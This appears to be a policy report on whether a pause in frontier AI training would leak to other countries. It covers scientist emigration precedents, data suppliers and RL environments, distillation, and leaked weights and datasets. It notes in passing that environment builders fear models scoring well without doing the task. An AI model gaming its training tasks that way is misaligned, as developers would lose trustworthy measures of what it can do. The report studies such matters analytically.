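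Much of the work that moved abroad did so without anyone emigrating. A professor in Boston could keep her job while a colleague in Israel did the experiment she could not fund. Almost 30% of American papers on these cells had foreign co-authors. The Americans worked with partners in flexible countries 3.9 times as often as with partners in constrained ones, compared with 1.5 times in the other two fields.

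### Dangerous viruses, 2014 to 2017

In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for "gain-of-function" experiments that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It asked researchers who already had money for such work to stop voluntarily. The pause lasted three years, until officials had a policy for judging the experiments.

Francis Collins, then head of the NIH, said the funding pause had halted 21 projects. The NIH later made exceptions for ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. It lifted the pause in December 2017, and case-by-case review replaced it. By early 2019 the government had cleared influenza projects led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam. Fouchier's case shows that a limit on funding can affect research in other countries, since his Dutch laboratory depended partly on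 American money.

No known study has counted the virologists who moved because of the pause. The best-known American laboratories in the field, Kawaoka's and that of Ralph Baric in North Carolina, stayed where they were. The pause affected only 21 projects, and nearly half of them received exceptions, so a few departures would be hard to detect in any statistics.

Some critics of the research believe that risky work continued in China with American support. An NIH grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York organisation, helped to pay for experiments at the Wuhan Institute of Virology that combined parts of different bat coronaviruses. The pause did not send this work to Wuhan, because the collaboration was already there and the grant had begun in mid-2014, before the pause. In 2016 the NIH decided that the pause did not cover the planned experiments, a decision that is still fiercely disputed.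 If the critics are right, officials misapplied the pause's definition of restricted research.

### What émigrés add where they arrive

Too few people moved in these cases to show how a large exodus affects the receiving country. Nazi Germany caused such an exodus when it began dismissing Jewish scientists from its universities in April 1933. Many of them went to the United States.

In *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (2014), the economists Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Fabian Waldinger measured the émigrés' effect on American chemistry. They used patents to identify German chemists' research fields, then compared patenting by American inventors in the émigrés' fields with patenting by American inventors in the fields of other German chemists. After 1933, patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields relative to the others.

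That comparison would mislead if chemists had come to America because their fields were already booming there. The economists therefore made a second estimate based on the fields of all the chemists the Nazis had dismissed, wherever they ended up, since American demand had no influence on who was dismissed. This estimate also showed a substantial increase. Most of the growth came from people new to the émigrés' fields, and American inventors already working in them did not become much more productive.

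In the earlier example of leakage, outsiders would have made 30 units of progress without a pause, and the paused companies gave up 80. If defectors raised the outsiders' progress by 31%, they would add about 9 units, a leakage rate of roughly 12%. This estimate is rough. The chemists stayed permanently and had decades to attract students, while a three-year pause would give defectors much less time to have the same effect. But a weak AI laboratory might have more to learn from a defector than the American chemical industry had to learn from Germany.

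Scientists who emigrate can also displace researchers in the country they move to. George Borjas and Kirk Doran studied the Soviet mathematicians who came to the United States after 1991. They found that American mathematicians whose specialities overlapped most with the newcomers' published less afterwards, and they saw little sign that the total output of mathematics grew. University posts and journal pages were limited, so the newcomers often took places that would otherwise have gone to Americans. A shortage of chips could have the same effect in AI. If a laboratory in Hangzhou already has more good ideas than it can test, an experiment by a researcher who moves there from California replaces one by a local colleague, and the laboratory gains only if the new experiment is better.

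### Differences from AI

| Limit | Equipment needed | Gain in pay from moving | Able hosts | When it would end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA rules | An ordinary laboratory for most work, P4 for human genes | Small, except for founders of companies | Many, but very few with P4 | Unclear; the NIH loosened the rules in stages |
| Stem-cell funding | A cell-culture laboratory, sometimes a second one | Usually small | Several US states and dozens of countries | No date; it depended on elections |
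| Virus funding pause | A high-containment laboratory | Usually small | Few | When a new policy was ready |
| AI pause | Tens of thousands of scarce chips for frontier training | Possibly millions of dollars a year | A few companies, mostly American or Chinese | It depends on the design |

An AI researcher who moves abroad can't take a data centre with her, whereas Gilbert could carry most of what he needed on an aeroplane. She is therefore less useful to most countries than a stem-cell biologist was to Singapore. A pause that limited only large training runs would leave work on training methods unrestricted, much as the NIH guidelines left work with synthetic DNA unrestricted. Some of the people who would otherwise have run the large experiments would switch to training methods, which they could do without leaving the country or breaking any rule.

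Differences in pay are the most likely reason for the older cases to understate how many researchers would move during an AI pause. When Levine asked heads of stem-cell laboratories for the most important factor in a possible move, 37% chose the strength of the network of collaborators and 15% chose state research funding. Moving between universities rarely made them rich. Frontier AI researchers have had offers worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and a rival that kept training during a pause could make more such offers.

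Losing an income can also push people to leave. The Washington think tank ITIF (2026) cites a survey of 1,000 researchers with NIH support, 13% of whom said their laboratories had lost people to other countries because of recent changes in NIH funding. Those changes threatened whole laboratories, whereas the 2001 rule affected one line of research. The 13% includes researchers whose laboratories lost only one person, so the share of researchers who left is probably much smaller. The survey still suggests that a company that kept paying its researchers during a pause would lose fewer of them to other countries than one that dismissed them.

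It was cheap to create a new place for stem-cell researchers to go. Levine asked scientists outside New Jersey to rate their interest in working there from one to ten. The average was 3.0 if the state's plans failed and 6.9 if it spent $380 million on buildings and grants. The same sum would not be enough to build a frontier AI lab. If one company paused, however, its researchers could move to rivals in San Francisco, which are already much better equipped than California's stem-cell laboratories were in 2004. Under a national pause, the main destination would be China, where far fewer researchers would want to live.

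None of the three limits had a reliable end date. Influenza researchers had already agreed in January 2012 to stop some experiments on bird flu for 60 days, and the halt lasted a year. Even after the stem-cell rule was repealed, a court briefly blocked federal funding again in 2010. Levine then surveyed stem-cell scientists again for *Policy uncertainty and the conduct of stem cell research* (2011). Of 370 respondents, 50 were delaying embryonic stem-cell work and 34 were moving away from it, according to California Healthline's *Survey*. For these scientists, the easiest response to uncertainty was to change what they studied, which they could do without changing employer. AI researchers could do the same during a pause if their companies gave them other work worth doing.

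## Data work during a pause

Researchers whose training runs had stopped could prepare data for the models their company planned to train after the pause. Data work includes cleaning text, writing and grading answers, and building practice tasks. It takes many people but far less computing power than training, so a pause that limited only training runs would leave almost all of it legal.

### From commission to training

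A new model first learns from web text, which developers filter with programs that remove duplicates, spam and badly written pages. It then learns from material people make for training. Experts write example answers, such as a lawyer's corrections to a contract, and other people grade the model's own answers. Developers now also spend heavily on practice environments for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task in software, receives a score and learns from it.

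Huxiu gives the example of a boss who says only that he wants to meet someone in Shanghai next week and would like the trip arranged. A developer might order such tasks after finding that its model handles vague instructions poorly. The supplier builds an imitation company with a mailbox, a calendar and a booking system, all sealed off from the real world. The model must work out from old messages whom the boss wants to see and spot any clash in his calendar. The mailbox must update when the model sends an email, and the supplier must be able to reset everything for the next attempt. Experts then break down "a well-arranged trip" into conditions that a grader can check. Some tasks have forty or fifty conditions, and a few have about a hundred.

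The supplier also has to test the task. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, consulted 18 people at laboratories and at start-ups that build environments. Those consulted worried most that a model would find a way to score well without doing the task, and closing such loopholes takes many rounds of testing. The task must also be hard but possible, and several of them wanted the model to succeed at least once in 64 or 128 attempts before training on it began.

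In training, the model attempts the task many times, and an algorithm reinforces whatever it did in the better attempts. A common algorithm, GRPO, gives each attempt a weight:

*weight = (score of the attempt − average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores*

If 4 of 64 attempts at a task score 1 and the rest score 0, each success has a weight of about +3.9 and each failure about −0.26. If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, all the scores equal the average and the model learns nothing. A developer may therefore drop a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time.

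Barber and Denain's interviewees said a task usually costs $200 to $2,000. A simple imitation website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of the office messaging program Slack about $300,000. Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates that the computing power to train on one task costs about $2,400, so a bad task can waste more money than it cost to buy.

### Suppliers and their workers

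*Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* (Hovde, 2025) reports that each leading laboratory was spending roughly $1 billion a year on this kind of work in 2025. Much of the money goes to specialist suppliers. The four in the table below are private companies that do not publish full accounts. Surge AI's 2024 revenue figure comes from its founder, and its later figures come from market trackers cited by aitrainer.work, a jobs site for data workers. Mercor's revenue figure comes from a financial document seen by The Information, as reported in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿* (茄子, 2026). Scale AI's figures come from *Bootstrapped Surge AI quietly surpassed Scale AI with $1B+ revenue* (TBPN Digest, 2025), and Turing's come from the company.

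| Supplier | Revenue | Workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Surge AI | About $1.2 billion in 2024; a rate of over $1.4 billion a year by early 2026 | About 120 staff and 50,000 vetted contractors |
| Mercor | $614 million in the first half of 2026 | More than 30,000 contractors in late 2025 |
| Scale AI | $870 million in 2024 | More than 1,000 staff in mid-2025 |
| Turing | About $300 million in 2024 | A pool of some 4 million people, by its own count |

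These numbers are rough. Contrary Research says Surge has more than a million labellers and experts, a count that may include people who seldom work. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) puts Scale's 2024 revenue above $1.4 billion.

Pay and location also vary widely. Recruiters advertise $400 an hour for American attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Scale built its early business on much cheaper labour in countries such as Kenya and the Philippines, and start-ups that copy websites hire programmers overseas. Feng (2025) visited an office in north-eastern China where Sapien AI, which recruits worldwide, had about 60 people labelling maps of Chinese streets.

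Laboratories also do much of their data work themselves. OpenAI is building its own team of data workers, and xAI has hired "AI tutors" since it began. People familiar with DeepSeek told Huxiu that nine in ten of its researchers work on data.

### Stockpiling

People could keep writing, testing and storing training tasks under a limit on training runs, because the limit applies later, when a model learns from the tasks. A company can check a new task's difficulty by running its existing model on it, which is ordinary use. The cap on computing power that Westover and Sheffield propose would also allow most of this work.

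Some data work needs a lot of computing power because suppliers use frontier models to generate material and to judge other models' attempts. Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, reports that Mercor spends more on this than on its own employees. A cap on a laboratory's own chips would not cover its suppliers' use of these models.

Suppose a company kept spending $1 billion a year on tasks at $1,000 each during a one-year halt. It would end the year with a million tasks, and training on them would take about $2.4 billion of computing power. OpenAI's projected spending on computing power for research and development in 2026 is about $19 billion. A company with that budget could train on all the tasks in under seven weeks if it used its computing power for nothing else, although it would probably spread the work out. Mercor, which has a commercial interest in the answer,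 estimates that frontier laboratories have so far obtained only 2% to 5% of the data they need, so the company would be unlikely to run out of tasks to buy.

Some of the tasks stockpiled during a pause would target the wrong weaknesses. Normally a laboratory trains a model on one batch of tasks, finds out what the model still can't do, and orders the next batch accordingly. During a pause it could test only the old model. It could store tasks that a person had solved but the old model always fails, and some of these would become useful once the model improved. But nobody could be sure which weaknesses a stronger model would have.

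Stockpiling data makes a pause less effective even if none of that data reaches outsiders. In the earlier example of leakage, companies inside the pause gave up 80 units of progress and outsiders gained an extra 12, a leakage rate of 15%. If stored data let the paused companies recover 20 units soon after they resumed, they would have given up only 60. The leakage rate would rise to 20%, and the total progress prevented would fall from 68 units to 48. Stored data would also contribute to the sudden jump that Belrose expected at the end of a pause.

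### When suppliers lose their customers

If the paused companies stopped buying data, their suppliers would have to find other customers quickly. Developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others build on, provided 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $560 million. Mercor's contractors would have received roughly $370 million of that. Most of the start-ups that build environments are even more exposed, since they have fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers.

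Two data suppliers have already lost major customers, as others might during a pause. After Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale in June 2025, OpenAI and other laboratories mostly stopped using Scale, because Meta might have learned what data they were ordering. Scale did not replace them with Chinese customers. Fenkell (2026), in *Training Data Is a National Security Asset*, writes on the company's behalf that it neither sells data to Chinese laboratories nor trains models for them, and has turned down revenue as a result. Appen, an Australian supplier, lost a Google contract in January 2024 that had brought in about $83 million the year before. Palazzolo, in *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders*, uses Appen as an example of data companies looking for new revenue when their customers cut back. Scale wants defence contracts, so it has much more to lose than Appen from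 selling to China.

Other American suppliers already sell to Chinese customers. In the best-known estimate, Forbes put spending by the six largest Chinese laboratories with American data companies at about $500 million a year. According to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, Forbes got the figure from two data-labelling entrepreneurs, who based it on estimates by executives at Tencent and ByteDance. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* notes that the figure covers all data services, not just practice environments. One supplier, AfterQuery, earns at least $50 million a year from Chinese customers.

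Mercor got about 2% of its revenue from Chinese laboratories in the second quarter, probably $6 million or $7 million. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, has since put the share below 1% and denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, according to Куликова in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*. His critics, the founders of Micro1 and Scale, are competitors. But Mercor plans to open an Asian office next year to win customers, including Chinese developers, according to Osawa in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

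Chinese laboratories are already buying data, so a pause would add only what they could not otherwise get or afford. If lower prices and eager sellers led them to spend 50% more, the extra $250 million would buy 250,000 tasks at $1,000 each, about ten times the 24,667 coding tasks DeepSeek used to train its V3.2 model. Using the extra tasks would take about $600 million of computing power, which a laboratory short of chips might not have. DeepSeek extracted its coding tasks from the public code site GitHub, so it didn't need a supplier for them.

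Opinions differ on how much American suppliers have helped Chinese laboratories so far. Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge sells environments to Moonshot and Z.ai, and that these played a "huge part" in improving the two companies' models. Huxiu's sources say that Moonshot seldom buys data from outside. The American researcher Nathan Lambert visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories in spring 2026 and found "almost no data industry" comparable to the American one. According to notes on his visit by bayesiansapien (2026), the laboratories often preferred to build environments themselves. Dagher argues that American suppliers should be cut off from Chinese laboratories because Chinese suppliers are weak. This argument is reasonable for now, but Chinese investors are trying to build up domestic suppliers. In September one of these suppliers, UniPat, was reportedly raising $300 million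 less than a year after it began.

Outside laboratories could also hire the same experts. A lawyer who lost her data work for OpenAI could do similar work for another supplier, and might not know which laboratory had ordered it. Chinese platforms pay much less. According to Novaknown's *China's Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026), those run by Alibaba and ByteDance offer 100 to 500 yuan, or about $15 to $75, for a task that can take hours. Few American lawyers would accept that, but China has plenty of lawyers, doctors and engineers, and its government has been encouraging them to do this work since June 2026. American experts would mainly be useful for tasks that depend on fluent English or American professional practice.

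### Limits on resale

The strongest existing protection is an exclusive contract. Two founders of environment companies told Barber and Denain that exclusivity makes a deal four to five times as expensive. Laboratories therefore leave some material non-exclusive, which lets its maker sell it to several customers. Even an exclusive contract generally covers the finished tasks, not the skill of making them, so a supplier that has built a simulated bank for Anthropic can build a different one for Tencent with many of the same people.

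American law barely restricts such sales. A Justice Department rule bars companies from selling Americans' personal data in bulk to China, but it expressly excludes data that do not relate to an individual, and most practice tasks contain only such data. Export law covers some intangible technology, and even giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, according to an essay from the Harvard Law Review. But an exercise in reviewing a merger contract is unlikely to count as controlled technology.

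Pressure on suppliers is growing anyway. Representative Michael McCaul has warned them to stop working for China if they want US government contracts. *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety* (2026), a Global Times commentary published by People's Daily Online, dismissed such demands. In November, two House committees recommended that Congress examine the sales. China may also restrict trade, since its commerce ministry has reportedly consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, about limiting transfers of important training data abroad.

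### Distillation

A laboratory can also get training data from a stronger model without hiring anyone. In distillation, it sends the model many questions, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. When a laboratory distils a competitor's model, usually against the terms of use, data moves across a border although nobody has changed jobs. Distillation suits laboratories that are behind because they tend to prefer training on good examples to large-scale reinforcement learning, according to one founder Barber and Denain interviewed.

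In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. In a *Nature* paper that September, DeepSeek replied that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs. It added that the web pages it had collected contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, so its own model might have learned from them indirectly.

The accusations made in 2026 are on a larger scale. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Anthropic, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). By September it had reported nearly 200 million exchanges in five campaigns (Сизов, *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek*, 2026). Anthropic attributed 151 million of these, made between May and July, to Alibaba. It also attributed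 more than 23 million from the same months to Moonshot, and 12.1 million from 14 days in July to DeepSeek (Internetua, *Побоюються витоку технологій*, 2026).

Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), made similar accusations in a joint advisory that month. They said six Chinese developers had made distillation the core of their strategy, probably with their government's knowledge. Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation on 30 September.

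These counts don't show how much the Chinese models improved, and they come mostly from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and wants tighter chip controls on China. But China's internet regulator took the September report seriously enough to examine DeepSeek and Moonshot. It was concerned that they had passed their own users' questions, some containing confidential information, to an American model.

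American companies try to prevent distillation by closing suspicious accounts and showing users only summaries of a model's reasoning, because the full reasoning is especially useful for training. Since September 2025 Anthropic has also refused service to companies with majority Chinese ownership. Export law is less precise. An article in Just Security argues that its rules suit transfers of fixed information between known parties and are poorly suited to a model that produces new text for anonymous users worldwide. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep its two newest models from foreigners. Lawfare reported that the company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, and within hours it withdrew both models for everyone. That would have stopped anyone from distilling them, but it also cut off all legitimate customers.

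Unlike these measures, a pause would prevent outside laboratories from copying newer models, because there would be none to copy. If the leading companies stopped training but kept selling their current models, outsiders could keep copying those until they had learned most of what they could from the models' answers. They would then need their own methods and tasks to make further progress.

Distillation is therefore the best reason to think leakage could be negative. Suppose outsiders would have made 30 units without a pause, and 10 of those would have depended on copying new frontier models. A pause removes those 10, while recruits and extra data from American suppliers add 6. Outsiders then make 26 units instead of 30, and the leakage rate is −4 ÷ 80, or −5%.

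The effect would be slow to appear, because a laboratory that started well behind could keep learning from existing models, perhaps for the whole of a six-month pause. It would also be weak if only one company paused, since its rivals would keep releasing better models to copy. A long halt by all the leading American companies would slow China considerably if the security agencies are right that distillation is central to Chinese development, but much less if Chinese laboratories mostly rely on their own data and methods.

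### Extending a pause to data work

A government could forbid paused companies to prepare data for frontier models, but the rule would be hard to apply inside a laboratory, where it might cover a researcher writing questions at her desk. The rule would also affect safety work, because developers use the same environments to train models and to test them. An employee of one start-up told Barber and Denain that requests for training environments outnumbered requests for testing ones by perhaps ten or twenty to one. Most of the work stopped would therefore be for training, but inspectors would need to tell the two apart, and a company could relabel training environments as testing ones.

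Stockpiling may be easier to control when the pause ends. Regulators could then limit how quickly a company trains on its stored tasks, or require new safety tests after each large batch. The company would keep its data and its suppliers would keep a customer, so the suppliers would have less reason to look for buyers outside the pause. A ban on buying data would push suppliers towards those buyers unless it also limited whom else they could supply.

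Dagher proposes limits of this kind, though as a measure against China and not as part of a pause. Suppliers could not sell custom data to listed Chinese developers. Before selling to anyone else, they would have to establish who owned the customer and what the data would be used to train. Whistleblowers could collect 10% to 30% of the penalties. Checking sales is more practical than checking millions of chatbot users because suppliers have fewer customers and, by one industry count, four American companies hold more than 75% of the market. Suppliers with offices and workers abroad would be harder to police, and a Chinese laboratory could still order from a supplier in another country.

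How much a rule would hurt harmless users depends on whether it restricts certain customers or certain data. A bank testing a model on loan applications needs much the same material as a laboratory teaching a model finance. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, writes that ordinary companies now use Mercor's services to adapt open models to their own work, with a fraction of the resources that a frontier model needs. Mercor expects to earn more from start-ups and large companies than from model developers by 2028, and to get less than a third of its revenue from model developers by 2030. A general ban on practice environments would increasingly hurt these start-ups and large companies, while a ban on supplying named developers would require little of them beyond some paperwork.

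Dagher would exempt publicly available datasets and environments, partly because American law protects speech and published information. Universities and small companies could then keep using public collections such as the Environments Hub, run by the start-up Prime Intellect. But a supplier's employee who wanted to help an outside laboratory could easily get round the ban by publishing the tasks instead of selling them.

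## Copies of datasets, code and model weights made before a pause

Once someone has published a dataset, code or model weights, nobody can reliably get them back, because copies are so easy to make and keep. A snapshot is a stored copy of any of these as they stood on one date. When a pause began, the paused companies, former employees and thieves might already have snapshots, as might thousands of strangers if the material was public.

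### What a copy costs

Meta trained its Llama 3 models in 2024 on roughly 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An English token averages about four characters, or four bytes, so that much text takes up about 60 terabytes. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up one terabyte.

In August 2026 a 30-terabyte hard disk cost $1,216, up from $495 a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Enterprise SSDs cost 18.6 times more than HDDs*. Two of these disks would hold the dataset for about $2,430, and the space needed for the model would cost about $40. These prices come from VDURA, which sells storage systems. Buyers without a long-term contract pay different prices because the main manufacturers have sold their large disks through 2027. An ordinary 8-terabyte disk cost about $400 in September, according to Gear Live's *A 2TB SSD Now Costs $400* (2026),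 so a hobbyist could store the dataset on eight of them for $3,200. 404 Media's *The AI Hard Drive Shortage* reports that the shortage is a serious problem for the Internet Archive and Wikimedia, but it would hardly deter anyone who wanted to keep one frontier model.

Copying is also quick. Over a connection of ten gigabits a second, the model takes about 13 minutes and the dataset about 13 hours. A company's whole store of raw data is much harder to copy. At VDURA's prices, 25,000 terabytes of mixed disk and flash storage costs $12.9 million, and copying that much over the same connection would take nearly eight months, so a thief would have to choose which data to take.

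Someone who wants to continue an unfinished training run needs the weights and several running figures for each weight, which the training program uses to calculate how that weight will change next. Together, these take up roughly 14 terabytes for a trillion-weight model, which still fits on one large disk.

### Copies that outlived restrictions

In 2020 the programmer Shawn Presser published Books3, a dataset containing the text of nearly 200,000 mostly pirated books. A Danish anti-piracy group got its main host to remove it in August 2023, but by then several companies had trained models on it, and copies still circulate on file-sharing networks. Courts and rights holders have had more success with identifiable companies. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion and to destroy the files it had downloaded from two other pirate libraries, though the settlement did not require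 it to destroy any models.

In December 2023, researchers at Stanford found that LAION-5B, a list of links to 5.85 billion captioned images, included more than a thousand links to images of child sexual abuse. LAION, the German non-profit behind the list, withdrew it and released a cleaned version eight months later. It could ask people who had the old version to replace it, but could not make them. Old copies do become less complete as web pages disappear, because they contain links instead of the images themselves.

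Model weights have also leaked. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access, and about a week later someone posted the weights on a file-sharing network. Meta sent takedown notices, but within days programmers had the smallest model running on laptops.

Export law also failed to stop encryption software from spreading abroad in the 1990s. The United States treated strong encryption software as a munition, but its rules did not cover printed books. Supporters of Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP printed the source code, took the books to Europe and scanned them. For the 1997 version, more than 70 volunteers worked through over 6,000 pages. Printing is not a practical way to export a frontier model, because a trillion weights would fill hundreds of millions of pages, but the code that trains one would fit in a few volumes.

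People also make copies before anything has disappeared. Around Donald Trump's first inauguration in 2017, volunteers and university libraries copied federal climate data that they feared his administration would delete. In February 2025 Harvard's law library published a copy of more than 311,000 datasets from the government's data portal, about 16 terabytes. If a government announced a pause months before it took effect, people who opposed it could use the time to copy datasets, code and model weights.

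These cases probably make copies look harder to suppress than they are, because files that vanish completely are seldom reported. All of them involve material that many people had already received. GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in 2022 and never released for download, has apparently not leaked. A pause could therefore do little about files that are already public, but how well companies guard private ones could still matter.

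### Saving open models before a ban

Anyone can download an open-weight model, and many of the best are Chinese. In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released its R1 model, US senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban imports of Chinese AI technology, but it did not pass. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) describes renewed talk of a ban in the summer of 2026. According to an Axios source quoted in Lawfare, leading American laboratories or their allies lobby for a ban every three to five months.

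Some users have responded by storing their own copies of models. In *White house just restrict the access to Chatgpt 5.6*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, one person was downloading models to a home server that mirrors itself to a second site. Another sealed portable disks in bags with desiccant and took them to a remote location. Participants had noticed that the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to shut down a model, and one took this as a guide to how much warning to expect. Others thought the whole discussion was a fever dream. Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* offers a more organised approach, in which users share open models and datasets directly with one another so that no single website holds the files.

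There is no known count of people who have stored models because of a proposed ban. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face CEO*, reports that Chinese models make up 41% of downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for open models. This figure measures popularity rather than how many copies people keep, because one company's servers may download the same file hundreds of times and keep none of them.

A ban would work best on computers that an organisation already controls. Another essay in Lawfare notes that in December 2025 Congress ordered the Pentagon to purge DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. The Pentagon can search its own machines, but Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether a general ban on open weights could be put into practice at all. Such a ban could probably keep open models out of large companies' products, but a government planning a pause should assume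 that anyone who wants an existing open model already has it.

### What a snapshot lacks

What a holder can do with a snapshot depends on which files it contains.

| Copy | What the holder can do with it | What the holder still needs to build something better |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Run the model, adapt it to new tasks, train smaller models on its answers | A training method, more data and many chips |
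| An unfinished training run | Finish it | The original code and data, and many chips |
| Training data | Filter it, study it, train on it | Code and many chips |
| Training code | Read it and reuse parts | Data, many chips, and people who understand the code |

Running a stolen trillion-weight model takes only a server or two, each with eight high-end chips. Training a successor takes tens of thousands of chips, and the copied code may not run well on them because engineers closely tailor it to one data centre's chips and network.

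Large training runs also break down often. When Meta trained the biggest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Experienced engineers can often tell a faulty chip from a flaw in the method before the problem wastes a week. Code seldom shows how they do this or which ideas they tried and abandoned, but a company's internal messages and experiment logs record some of it. Meta published the logbook of an earlier model, OPT-175B, in which its engineers described their failed runs and restarts. A thief who took the logs along with the code would have a much better snapshot, though it would still lack the tasks that people wrote during the pause.

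### Whether the know-how would fade

The best-known argument that such unwritten skill can disappear concerns nuclear weapons. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that if design stopped and no new designers learned from the old ones, the weapons would be partly "uninvented". A country could still use the surviving textbooks and diagrams to build a bomb, but it would have to rediscover much of the craft, and that might take long enough for other countries to notice. The version in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996) suggests a gap of about two generations.

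Their first piece of evidence is that the Manhattan Project's physicists badly underestimated the work. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer thought that six people might solve the theoretical problems of the bomb. By 1945 Los Alamos had about 3,000 technical staff, many of them working on practical problems such as casting metal and shaping explosives.

Countries that tried to copy the atomic bomb also struggled. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American design in June 1945. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article by Mackenzie and Spinardi, reports that the Soviet Union took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several of its scientists had worked on the original. Pakistan reportedly received a tested Chinese design and still spent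 several years mastering the implosion system.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of the American weapons laboratories, who insisted that computer programs could not replace a designer's judgement. Some opposed a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a motive to say so. But the computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs, agreed.

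MacKenzie concedes that the history of copying is hard to interpret. Most of these countries also had to produce their own plutonium or enriched uranium, so nobody knows how quickly they would have finished if someone had given them the material. Similarly, when an AI laboratory with good engineers and few chips falls behind, it is hard to say how much of the delay comes from a lack of skill.

An AI pause would probably be far shorter than two generations, so a more relevant precedent is the voluntary three-year halt to nuclear tests that began in 1958. Some senior designers left during it, and those who remained came to trust their computer programs more. When testing resumed, one test showed that the designers had badly underestimated how ageing affected certain weapons. AI developers also rely on prediction, using small training runs to estimate the results of large ones. After three years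 without a large run, they might still have all their files but be wrong about what would happen when they used them.

Most proposed pauses would still let companies run their models and train small ones, so many of the relevant skills would stay in use. MacKenzie similarly points out that engineers at nuclear power stations learn things that are useful for making bombs.

#### The Nth Country Experiment

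In the 1960s, Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, tested whether people who knew nothing about weapons design could design an atomic bomb from public sources. It hired three young physicists to try. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) recounts that they began in the university library and worked part-time for about three years. When they wanted to test something, they described the experiment in writing, and experienced designers worked out the result and sent it back through an intermediary. The physicists submitted their design in 1967, and a weapons designer later told them it would have exploded with a force of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb.

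The experiment is strong evidence that secrecy about the basic design gave little protection. It is weaker evidence against MacKenzie and Spinardi, because nobody built the bomb. The three never had to cast plutonium or find out why a detonator had failed, and they benefited from other people's experience through the replies to their test requests. Nautilus concludes that a country's main difficulty would be getting the fissile material.

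The gap between a design and a working product is smaller in AI than in bombs. The design of a training run is largely a program, and anyone with enough chips can run it. A mistake wastes computing time, but the engineers can try again the next day. The physicists' result therefore applies better to AI than to bombs, provided the outside group has the chips. DeepSeek, which staffed a frontier laboratory largely from Chinese universities, fits this view.

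#### Stored models as a source of skill

MacKenzie and Spinardi considered whether bought equipment could replace experience. They called such equipment "black boxes" because people can use it without the skills needed to make it. Iraq bought furnaces, presses, precise measuring instruments and computer programs for its nuclear programme. By 1991 it had at least five bomb designs, but none was practical, partly because it lacked skilled people.

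A model that writes code is more helpful to its buyer than a furnace, because it can write a missing program, explain an error message and suggest the next experiment. It can do these things equally well after ten years in storage, whereas a designer's skill is lost when he retires. This is a serious problem for the uninvention argument, which depends on skills being lost when the people who have them die. As models take over more AI research, a stored model will replace more of what an experienced engineer knows.

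But an open model is trained mainly on public code and papers, and may contain little about the leading laboratories' unpublished methods. Engineers using it would also still need experiments to learn how a new method behaves on 50,000 chips. Missing know-how would probably delay an outside group with enough chips by months, and a good coding model would shorten that delay. A modern Nth Country Experiment could test this guess by giving a few capable engineers with no frontier experience an open model, the public literature and a large cluster, and seeing how close to the frontier they get. No laboratory is known to have published such a test.

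### How quickly a snapshot ages

Files do not wear out in the way that skills do, but they can fall behind. Algorithmic progress means that developers need less computing power each year to reach the same capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly this happens. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale, and then assumed that

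*capability = k × ln(training compute) + b*

Here *k* measures how much capability rises with computing power, and *b* measures the quality of the methods. They estimated *k* from three families of Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, and got an average of 0.168. Among the best models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The computing power needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of *e*^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

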